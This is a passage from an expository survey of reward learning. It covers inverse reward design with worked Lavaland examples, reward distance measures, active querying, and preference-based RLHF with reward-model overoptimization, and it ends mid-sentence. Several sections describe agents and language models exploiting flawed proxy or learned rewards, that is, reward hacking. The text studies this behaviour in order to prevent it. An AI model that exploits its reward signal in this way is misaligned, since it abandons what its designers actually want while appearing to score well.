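Shah and colleagues tried to infer the reward using weak assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still permits the negated reward, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned the planner, and the observer inferred the reward by working backwards through the network. On simulated people, this could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned imprecisely, and its errors outweighed the benefit, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person usually did better.

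An alternative is to model the biases explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people who hold false beliefs and give too much weight to the near future, and infers their preferences, beliefs and biases together from their actions. Even then, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating a person's systematic biases as random noise can make inference so poor that the observer would do better to keep the initial guess and ignore the behaviour. With a correct model, however, biased people revealed more about their reward than rational ones in three test domains, because their behaviour varied more with the reward. In the corridor, a rational person walks to Goal whether it is worth 1 or 10, but someone who gives up on small, distant rewards would walk there only if it is worth 10.

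Skalse (2025) argues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it is useful to ask how wrong a model can be before the inference fails. A wrong model creates a different problem from ambiguity, because more data can rule out the true reward and leave the observer confident in another. This can't happen with a correct model, since the true reward is always among those that fit, even if many others fit too.

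### More environments and more kinds of evidence

If the observer can trust a model of the person, they can learn more about the reward by watching the person in new environments. After someone swaps the wires in the corridor, a person who wants to reach Goal starts pressing "left", which rules out a liking for the "right" button. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that the inferred reward transfers to new environments, even without full identification, if the dynamics of the observed environments are different enough (their transition matrices must be linearly independent).

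Combining kinds of evidence also helps, but only if their ambiguities differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together narrow down the true reward more than either does alone whenever each distinguishes between some rewards that the other does not. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so varying the environment looks more promising.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas in simulation. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards the most, because each one implies that the chosen actions are better than many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed it the most. Emergency stops, in which a person halts the agent, narrowed it the least in both cases. Even unlimited feedback from one environment left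 some ambiguity. This is compatible with the result for noisy comparisons of fragments. The paper treats answers as error-free, so its evidence shows which of two runs is better, but not by how much.

Their algorithm therefore chooses informative environments first, then inexpensive questions within each. In environments it had not used, the inferred rewards led to much smaller losses than rewards inferred from evenly spread questions with the same budget. The method still assumes that people answer according to their true reward. Someone who always picked the worse run would give the same answers as a reliable person with the negated reward, so comparisons alone still can't separate goals from planning errors.

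### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Researchers often need to compare an inferred reward with another one, and the raw numbers are a poor guide. In the two-place world, the shaped reward looks very different from the true one although they are equivalent for an optimal agent. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, review measures that avoid this problem. The best known, EPIC, first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all shaped variants:

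C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state, and E is the average over them. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the canonical forms of two rewards and defines the distance between the rewards as √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

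With X and Y equally likely, both the true and the shaped reward become 0.5 for steps that end in Y and −0.5 for steps that end in X, so their distance is 0. The doubled reward becomes 1 and −1, and its distance from the true reward is also 0. The harsher reward is 0.53 away from the true reward, even though it has the same optimal policy. So a distance of 0 is reassuring, but a large distance doesn't prove that the optimal behaviour differs.

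The averages in EPIC are reliable only if the sample covers most transitions, which is rare in practice. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between pairs of squares. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The missing transitions distort the averages, so some of the shaping remains in the standardized reward. STARC, another family of measures, bounds the worst loss from using one reward in place of another, but the variants that track this loss best need value functions, which take a lot of computation in large environments.

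Nyanhongo and colleagues' own measure, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form so that shaping cancels better when the sample is sparse. They tested it in seven domains, from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. Rewards inferred from the same agent were closer together under SRRD than under the earlier sample-based measures, and rewards from different agents were further apart. SRRD is therefore useful for checking whether separate batches of evidence lead to similar rewards. But if the inference uses the same wrong model of the person for every batch, the rewards can be similar and still be wrong.

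### Enough for the decision at hand

The evidence rarely singles out one reward, so a realistic aim is to find a set of rewards that agree on the decisions the agent will face. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similar aim for games in which a learner infers the reward of an agent that responds to the learner. It seeks only "strategic identifiability" rather than an exact match with the true reward.

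Under all four rewards, the agent in the two-place world should go to Y. Suppose a new gate charges a one-time toll of 15, on the same scale as the true reward, for moving from X to Y. Reaching Y is worth 10 under the true, shaped and harsher rewards, so the agent should stay in X. Under the doubled reward, reaching Y is worth 20, so the agent should pay the toll. A designer who has seen only optimal behaviour cannot tell which choice is right, but one who has seen noisy behaviour and knows β can.

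The designer needs different evidence if the agent is clumsy. Suppose there is no toll, but the agent slips out of Y on 30 per cent of its steps there. Going to Y is still worth 7.9 under the true reward, but it is worth −2.8 under the harsher one, so under that reward the agent would do better never to leave X. The designer therefore has to find out how bad it is to leave Y before sending the agent there.

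## Inferring the true reward from the proxy and its context

A designer's proxy reward is evidence about the true reward. Alice, the engineer who forgot about lava, tried her reward on lawns and dirt paths and kept it because the robot behaved well there. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat her reward as an observation about what she wants, made with a particular environment in mind, rather than as the definition of what she wants.

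They compare this inference to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Alice's reward contains no penalty for lava, but on a map without lava a penalty would have changed nothing, so its absence doesn't mean she is indifferent to lava.

Like Alice, the designer in Marklund and colleagues' model writes the proxy without knowing the environment the agent will face. Inverse reward design adds a second environment, the one the designer had in mind, which the proxy does depend on.

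### The assumption and the formula

The method assumes only that the better a proxy makes the agent behave in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to choose it. It assumes nothing about how the proxy performs in other environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with rewards that are weighted sums of features. A feature is something the agent can count, such as the number of grass cells on a path. If φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals for a run ξ and w is a list of weights, the reward for the run is w·φ(ξ), each total multiplied by its weight and then added up. Let w\* be the true weights and w̃ the proxy weights. An agent that plans with w̃ in the training environment M̃ produces certain feature totals on average, written φ̃. The true value of its behaviour is then w\*·φ̃, and the probability that the designer chooses this proxy is

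P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) = exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z̃(w\*).

This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to choosing a reward instead of an action, so a designer with a larger β is more likely to choose a proxy whose behaviour earns a high true reward. Z̃(w\*) is the sum of exp(β w\*·φ) over the behaviour of every proxy she could have chosen, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Bayes' rule turns this around. If P(w) is the prior, the probability that w is the true reward before anyone has seen the proxy, then the posterior, the probability afterwards, is

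P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w) × P(w).

The proxy's weights affect the posterior only through the behaviour φ̃, so if two proxies lead to the same behaviour in training, the robot learns the same thing from either.

### A posterior by hand

Suppose the training map has no lava and offers two paths to the target, one without grass and one with four grass cells. The designer could choose a proxy that sends the robot through the grass or one that sends it along the other path, and she chose the second. For simplicity, the robot always takes the best path under its proxy, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow it some randomness. There are three candidates for the true weights on grass and lava, with equal priors, and β is 1.

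| True weights (grass, lava) | Value of grass-free path | Value of grass path | Probability of the designer's choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −4 | 0.982 | 0.495 |
| (−1, −10) | 0 | −4 | 0.982 | 0.495 |
| (+1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

For each candidate that penalizes grass, the probability of her choice is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. For the candidate that rewards grass, it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁴) = 0.018. Dividing each candidate's probability by the total over all the candidates, 1.982, gives the posterior.

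The designer's choice of proxy is strong evidence about whether she likes grass, but it can't separate the two candidates that differ only on lava, whatever the value of β. The result for grass does depend on β. With β = 0.25, the probability that she likes grass rises to about 0.16, because a careless designer could more easily have picked the wrong proxy.

### Why the constant is hard to compute

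In this example, only the constant Z̃ distinguishes the candidates. The grass-free path has feature totals of zero, so exp(β w·φ̃) is 1 for every candidate, while Z̃ is 1.02 for a designer who dislikes grass and 55.6 for one who likes it. A designer who liked grass would have had a much better option, so her actual choice would be surprising.

This is easy to calculate with two proxies, but with continuous weights, Z̃ is an integral over infinitely many. Evaluating each proxy means solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Standard sampling methods don't need the constant that makes a posterior add up to 1, because it is the same for every candidate and cancels when they compare two of them. But Z̃(w) differs between candidates and doesn't cancel, so statisticians call the problem doubly intractable.

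Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The robot plans once with each sampled proxy, records the resulting feature totals and reuses them for every candidate w. The researchers found it helped to add a term for the behaviour that is optimal under w. This makes sense because that behaviour contributes the largest term to the full sum, and a small sample could easily miss it.

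The other approximation adds up over runs instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

With this constant, the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with the proxy on the training map, treats the resulting behavior as β identical expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. A higher β represents more trust in the designer. In the example above, each path corresponds to one proxy, so this method gives the same posterior. In general the posterior can differ, because this method also counts runs that none of the available proxies would have produced.

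### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot still has to decide how to act on its posterior. Suppose it faces a map on which the short route crosses one lava cell and the detour crosses six grass cells. A robot that takes the proxy (−1, 0) literally chooses the short route, because that route scores 0 and the detour scores −6.

An alternative is to maximise the expected reward. With linear rewards, this is the same as planning with the average weights, which are −0.98 for grass and −4.95 for lava. The short route is then worth −4.95 and the detour −5.89, so the robot still drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava has a weight of −4.95. Averaging discards the posterior's information that lava might be twice as bad, or harmless. If the prior had also included an equally likely candidate with a weight of +10 on lava, the average would have been 0, and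 the robot would have ignored lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and choose the run whose worst reward under any of them is highest:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i·φ(ξ).

The short route's worst reward is −10 and the detour's is −6, so the robot takes the detour. Drawing more samples makes the robot more cautious, because an unlikely candidate can affect its choice only if it is sampled. The candidate with a posterior probability of 0.009 would appear in about 9 per cent of sets of ten samples and 99 per cent of sets of five hundred.

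The robot can look for the worst case over the whole run, as in the formula, or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward penalises lava by 10 and ignores ice, and another does the reverse. A path that crosses one cell of lava and one of ice has a worst case of −10 over the whole run, but −20 if the robot picks the worst reward for each cell. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect that this is because their samples were imperfect. The whole-run version needs a single sample that gives every dangerous terrain a bad value, while the step-by-step version can take those values from different samples.

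### Choosing a zero point

Worst-case planning is flawed in a way that averaging isn't, because its decision can depend on how the designer happened to define the features. Suppose she replaces the number of lava cells entered with 1 minus that number, so that a penalty of 10 for entering lava becomes a bonus of 10 for avoiding it. Her preferences haven't changed, and the difference in value between the routes is unchanged under every candidate reward.

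But the short route is now worth 0 whether or not lava matters. The detour is worth −6 if lava is harmless and −6 + 10 = 4 if it isn't. Its worst case is −6, so the robot drives through the lava. In general, if one option scores zero on every feature, the robot chooses an alternative only if that alternative is better under every sampled reward.

The posterior cannot resolve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it stays the same when a constant is added to the features of every run. Rewards are meaningful only relative to each other, so the robot has to subtract a reference value from each run's reward before looking for the worst case. The researchers considered three reference values. The first is the reward of the run's starting state, which tends to make the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second is the reward of the behaviour φ̃ from training, which makes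 the robot try to reproduce what it did there. The third is a measure of how much reward is available on the map under each sampled w, so that a run has to do well relative to its alternatives.

Using the training behaviour as the reference point fixes the problem in the example. The training path enters no lava, so it scores 1 on the new feature. Relative to that path, the short route scores −1 on this feature and the detour scores 0, which restores their worst cases of −10 and −6. This reference point also performed best in the preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for the robot to find a similar path. The researchers expect the best choice of reference point to depend on the situation.

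### The Lavaland experiments

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland, a grid in which the robot moves in four directions towards a target. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The true reward, which was the one Alice intended, penalised lava. The four experimental conditions differed in what the robot could sense.

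| Condition | What the robot senses | How lava can mislead a literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training never tested the proxy's weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Indicators for dirt, grass and target from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | The proxy gives lava an arbitrary reward |
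| Classifier features | A classifier's label for each cell: dirt, grass or target | The classifier can label lava as the target |

In the reward hacking condition, both sensors always agree in training, so rewards based on either one explain the designer's choice equally well. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore goes only to cells that both sensors identify as the target. In the last two conditions, the designer has no indicator for lava. For the raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells to predict rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1, respectively. The formula also gives lava a reward, which nobody has checked.

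The outcome measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava in fewer runs than those that followed the proxy literally, and they avoided it reliably when the features were simple indicators. Results were similar with raw observations, even though the designer had neither penalised lava nor given the robot a feature that identified it. Many linear formulas fit dirt, grass and target equally well but assign different rewards to lava, so some of the sampled rewards penalised it heavily.

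Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robots did worse because a map contains many lava cells, and the classifier only had to mistake one of them for the target. Inverse reward design also did worse because it has to find a reward that explains the behaviour in training and work out how uncertain that reward is elsewhere, and both are harder once a classifier has turned the observations into labels. If the classifier labels a lava cell "target", the robot has no sign that anything is unusual.

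These results show the idea can work, but the test favoured it. The researchers first compared several versions of the planner on the features from the first two conditions and used the best one in the main experiment. No person designed a reward. The program picked the proxy at random in the first two conditions, and the researchers set the target values in the others.

Lavaland also contained no unfamiliar terrain worth visiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. In an environment full of new things, the robot might do nothing useful. They expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what the robot should ask the designer. Later work has mostly taken this approach, using more evidence to narrow the posterior.

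### A separate proxy for each environment

More evidence could come from more training environments. The usual practice is to look for one reward that works in all of them, which often means that a change that fixes one environment breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different proxy for each environment and leave it to the robot to combine them. If the designer chooses each proxy independently, given the true reward, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by one likelihood for every environment:

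P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N).

Suppose the designer from the worked example gets a second training map, where one path crosses a lava cell and the other crosses two grass cells. She writes a new proxy that penalises lava and ignores grass, so the robot takes the grass path. Her two proxies contradict each other about grass, but this doesn't matter because the inference uses only the behaviour they produce. The probability of her second choice is 0.12 if lava is harmless to her, 0.9997 if lava has a reward of −10, and 0.88 if she likes grass. Multiplying these by the earlier posterior raises the probability of the candidate (−1, −10) from 0.495 to 0.88.

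Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to adjust reward weights for five grid maps, once setting a separate reward for each map and once setting a single reward for all five. In the other, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table while keeping its distance from a person's head and torso and from a vase. The researchers then measured regret in new environments, meaning the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Averaged over both studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time than designing a single one, scored 84.6 per cent higher on ease of use and led to 69.8 per cent less regret.

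To check whether separate design did better only because it used Bayesian inference, the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards, treating each as an observation from all the environments. This reduced the single rewards' regret in the grid study, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

Three further experiments with 80 participants each tested when the method helps. On average, separate design took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types on a map, the trade-off was trivial with either method, and with all five, the designer had to get every weight right at once even for a single map. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in all four cases.

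The experiments also showed that easier maps were less informative. Participants took less time on a map when many rewards would produce the right path, but a correct answer then ruled out fewer rewards. Maps on which few rewards worked were harder but led to lower regret afterwards.

In all of these experiments, participants saw the desired path and only had to find weights that produced it. The results therefore show that separate design makes it easier to translate a known behaviour into a reward, but Alice also has to decide what the right behaviour is. Ratner and colleagues' robots also planned with the average of the posterior, so they were not especially cautious about things that none of the maps contained.

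### Questions about second-best behaviour

A designer's final proxy shows which behaviour she considers best in training, but not how she ranks the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys flights. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, and the program picks a 6-dollar flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the program picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight she wanted, so she leaves the proxy as it is. Later, the program has to choose between a cheap overnight flight and a slightly more expensive daytime one. It buys the overnight flight, though Alice would prefer the other, because her proxy has no penalty for flying overnight.

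Inverse reward design would treat the penalty for overnight flights as uncertain, but it couldn't determine what the penalty should be. A person who knew only that Alice had preferred the nonstop flight would also have to guess. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the program ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. With one, the program would buy the 6-dollar flight, and with the other, an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her preference for the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

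Such questions can extract far more information than a single choice. If the designer makes no mistakes and picks the best of ten proxies, there are ten possible outcomes. If she compares them in pairs, she can reveal the complete ranking, which has 3,628,800 possible outcomes. Not every question is equally useful, so the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain:

H[answer] − E(H[answer | true reward]).

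H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true reward. Subtracting it keeps the program from asking questions that the designer would answer almost at random.

A designer may find it hard to judge whole reward functions, so Mindermann and colleagues also tested questions in which she sets the weights of one or a few features while the program fixes the rest. They tried both kinds of question in a flight task with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot or cold objects. With small sets of randomly chosen rewards, as few as five questions produced an inferred reward that did better in new environments than the one from full inverse reward design. Larger sets were better for the first question, when the program still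 had to learn roughly what the designer wanted. Questions chosen for their information content did substantially better than random ones.

Planning also took less computation. For a question with five options, the normalizing constant has only five terms, and the program can calculate how the agent behaves under a pool of 100 proxies before asking any questions. A small pool is enough because many rewards lead to the same behaviour, which makes it harder to infer a reward but helps here.

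However, all the answers came from a simulated designer that followed the assumed formula with the same β that the inference used. The study shows how much information good questions could get from a person who fits the model, but not how accurately people would answer.

### Choosing the environment

No question can reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues note that their method cannot learn the weight of lava on a map without lava, because the behaviour each proxy produces there is equally good whether or not lava matters. In the worked example, after the designer's first choice, asking her to choose again on the lava-free map would be expected to yield 0.05 bits of information, compared with 0.72 bits for the map with the lava cell.

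The program can therefore look for environments as well as questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) generates environments in which the current proxy is likely to cause high regret and asks the designer for a new reward in them. In its experiments, robotics experts confirmed that the proposed environments were edge cases with undesirable behaviour. The method is not guaranteed to find such cases, and it needs a realistic distribution of environments to search, as does the algorithm of Larian and colleagues, which also picks environments. Alice would have to supply a simulator that could generate lava, which she is unlikely to do if she has never thought of lava.

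*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines queries to the designer with risk aversion. The designer answers queries that each cover several environments. The agent then samples rewards from the updated posterior and either assumes the lowest sampled reward for each state or receives a penalty where the samples disagree. Using both methods seems sensible, because queries can resolve uncertainty that somebody foresaw, but only caution can address the rest.

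### What the inference takes for granted

The posterior can favour the true reward only if the prior includes something close to it. If the worked example had left out the candidate (−1, −10), the posterior would have put 0.98 on the candidate that penalises grass but not lava, and even worst-case planning would have sent the robot through the lava. A designer who lists a lava penalty among the candidates has already thought of lava, so the method is most valuable when the space of rewards is rich enough to contain penalties that nobody listed, as it was with the raw observations in Lavaland.

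A richer space doesn't guarantee this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values, where probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a similar mistake, in which the true reward depended on combinations of features but the inference considered only simple weighted sums. The posterior became narrow and the agent still did badly in new environments, so a narrow posterior isn't evidence that the inference has succeeded.

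Inverse reward design also assumes that the proxy works in training. If the designer of the corridor submitted the reward with the mistaken bonus at A without watching the agent, the method would infer that she probably wants the agent to stay there. The assumption is reasonable for a designer who tests the reward and corrects it until the behaviour looks right. It is less safe for people like those Booth and colleagues observed, about half of whom submitted a flawed reward.

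β allows for occasional mistakes, but the model treats them as random. If a designer makes the same mistake in every environment, the product of likelihoods counts it as independent evidence each time. In the worked example, the choice on one map favours a dislike of grass over a liking for it by odds of about 55 to 1. If the designer made the same choice on five such maps because of one misunderstanding, the odds would be about 485 million to 1.

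The inference can also go wrong if the robot misjudges which rewards the designer could have written. Suppose Alice's software accepted only negative weights on grass. Every available proxy would then have avoided the grass, so the robot could learn nothing from her choice, and all three candidates should keep a probability of one third. A robot that assumes she could have rewarded grass would reduce the third candidate's probability to 0.009. The blog post *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes experiments in a 20-by-20 grid with lava, where the robot is wrong about which options the person has.

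Contradictory evidence can be a sign that one of these assumptions has failed, but multiplying likelihoods hides the contradiction. Suppose the designer avoids a path with four grass cells on one map and then, on another, prefers a path with six grass cells to one without any. The product gives a probability of 0.79 that she likes grass, because six is more than four. It would be more natural to suspect that the model misinterprets one of the choices. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose that when two sources lead to conflicting rewards, the agent should fall back on a broader distribution over rewards. Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, struck a good balance between caution and usefulness in a toy environment. A broader distribution makes the agent more cautious or more inclined to ask, but the agent also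 learns less from sources that were reliable.

Computation limits all of these methods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve a planning problem for every proxy they consider, which is feasible on a small grid. With reinforcement learning, each proxy requires a full training run. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* calls the direct approach intractable and leaves open how to combine reward inference with reinforcement learning efficiently.

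A recent method related to worst-case planning needs no model of the designer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, and optimises the agent for the worst of them. The designer then has to justify only the correlation, instead of a prior, a list of possible proxies and a value for β. But the correlation contains no information about which environments the designer had in mind, so the agent can't use them to work out which parts of the proxy to trust.

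## Correcting a proxy with human judgements

Inverse reward design uses the designer's choice of proxy as evidence, so it gives no information about things that didn't affect that choice. Human comparisons of the robot's behavior can supply what the proxy leaves out. Alice wrote her reward without thinking of lava, but if she watches one recording of the robot driving into lava and another of it going around through the grass, she can easily say which is better. She doesn't need to put a number on how bad lava is.

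### From comparisons to a reward

Most researchers turn such choices into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model. If R(τ) is the return of a run τ, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))).

In the corridor, the written reward includes a mistaken bonus of 0.2 for every step that ends in A. Under the true reward, walking from A to Goal is worth 0.81 and staying at A is worth 0, so a person who fits the model prefers the walk with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.81) = 0.69. Under the written reward, the same two runs are worth 0.81 and 2.00, so the predicted probability is only 0.23.

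Suppose 69 of 100 answers favour the walk. The usual measure of fit is the sum of −log P over the answers, where P is the probability the reward assigns to the answer the person chose. A lower total means a better fit. The written reward scores 109 and the true reward scores 62. A learning program adjusts the reward to lower the total.

In the basic loop, the agent produces runs, a person compares pairs of them, a neural network learns to predict the person's choices, and the agent trains on the network's output as its reward. The agent's new runs then provide new pairs to compare. Robotics researchers often show people short fragments of runs. With language models, each run is a complete answer to a prompt, and researchers call the network a reward model.

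### A learned reward is another proxy

The network learns from a limited set of comparisons, and the agent then seeks whatever the network scores highly, including behaviour that no comparison covered. Even a network with a low error on the training data can make mistakes that the agent exploits. Suppose only one in a thousand steps in the corridor data ends in A, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.2 for those steps. Its average error is 0.0002 per step, yet an agent that maximises it stays at A and loses the whole 0.81. If the data contained a tenth as many of these steps, the average error would fall to 0.00002 and the agent would behave just as badly. The average weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the data, which can be far less often than the agent repeats it.

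*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports this problem in language models. Reward models that were accurate on answers from an existing dataset, but inaccurate on the answers of the model being trained, tended to cause reward hacking. Even a perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than some less accurate ones when it gave the initial model's answers very similar scores. Reward shaping addresses this second problem, in which the reward ranks answers correctly but its signal is too weak to learn from quickly.

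Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from using a proxy reward grows as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each of them, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one.

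They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original language model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10.0 for sixty thousand. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas, in which α and β are fitted constants:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
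- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested its prediction for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance.

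Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the small model would then be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. The gold score would rise half as fast as the small model's score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

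### More data, more rounds

Those experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

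Fresh comparisons help more, because a reward model that learns from the current agent's behaviour can correct the mistakes that agent has begun to exploit. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank with each round of comparisons. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

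Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much can be gained from a given number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

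where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support any higher bound, and further optimisation mostly adds risk.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, grew 500-fold from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score closely followed a straight line in √log M, which rises by only 40 per cent over that range. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is uncertain in that case, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57 per cent. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gains reflect a greater variety of prompts as well as more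 answers.

If each further comparison adds less information than the last, it seems wasteful to collect thousands of them to learn what the designer already knows how to write down.

### Learning only the correction

Any true reward r equals the proxy plus some correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The designer supplies the proxy, and the comparisons only have to determine g. In the corridor with the mistaken bonus, g can be −0.2 for steps that end in A.

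*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train robots. A neural network learns the correction from comparisons, and its inputs include the value of the written reward. The researchers tried written rewards from three sources: simple formulas such as the distance between hand and object, programs written by GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. In simulated manipulation and walking tasks, all three versions learned faster than PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

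A written reward also limited the damage from wrong answers. The table shows how often simulated robots managed to press a button when some of the answers were wrong.

| Method | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reward learned from comparisons | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Simple formula plus correction | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5's reward plus correction | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Reward from demonstrations plus correction | 46.5% | 28.8% |

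The method even worked when the researchers reversed the sign of a simple formula. Since the network took the formula's value as an input, it could learn that lower values went with better behaviour. However, Cao and colleagues rescale the written reward to a standard deviation of 1 and limit the correction to between −1 and 1, so it can't fully cancel a larger mistake.

In another test, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster and succeeded more often with this approach than with PEBBLE. But the screen displayed each fragment's total reward above the animation "as a soft reference". The volunteers may have relied on those numbers, so the test gives little evidence of how well people judge from behaviour alone.

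Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the same approach on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, and it did poorly. The tomato task shows why. An agent trained on the proxy heads straight for the sprinkler and passes a few tomatoes on the way. All the comparisons are between runs of this agent, and the better runs pass more of the same tomatoes. The learned correction therefore raises the reward for that part of the grid, which gives the agent even less reason to visit the tomatoes elsewhere. This proxy leads the agent away from its task, unlike a hand-to-object formula, which at least leads a robot towards it. The researchers also kept the limit on the correction, which may have contributed to the poor results.

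### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a different way to choose the comparisons and a different way to learn from them. They call the method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It requires a reference policy, such as an existing controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

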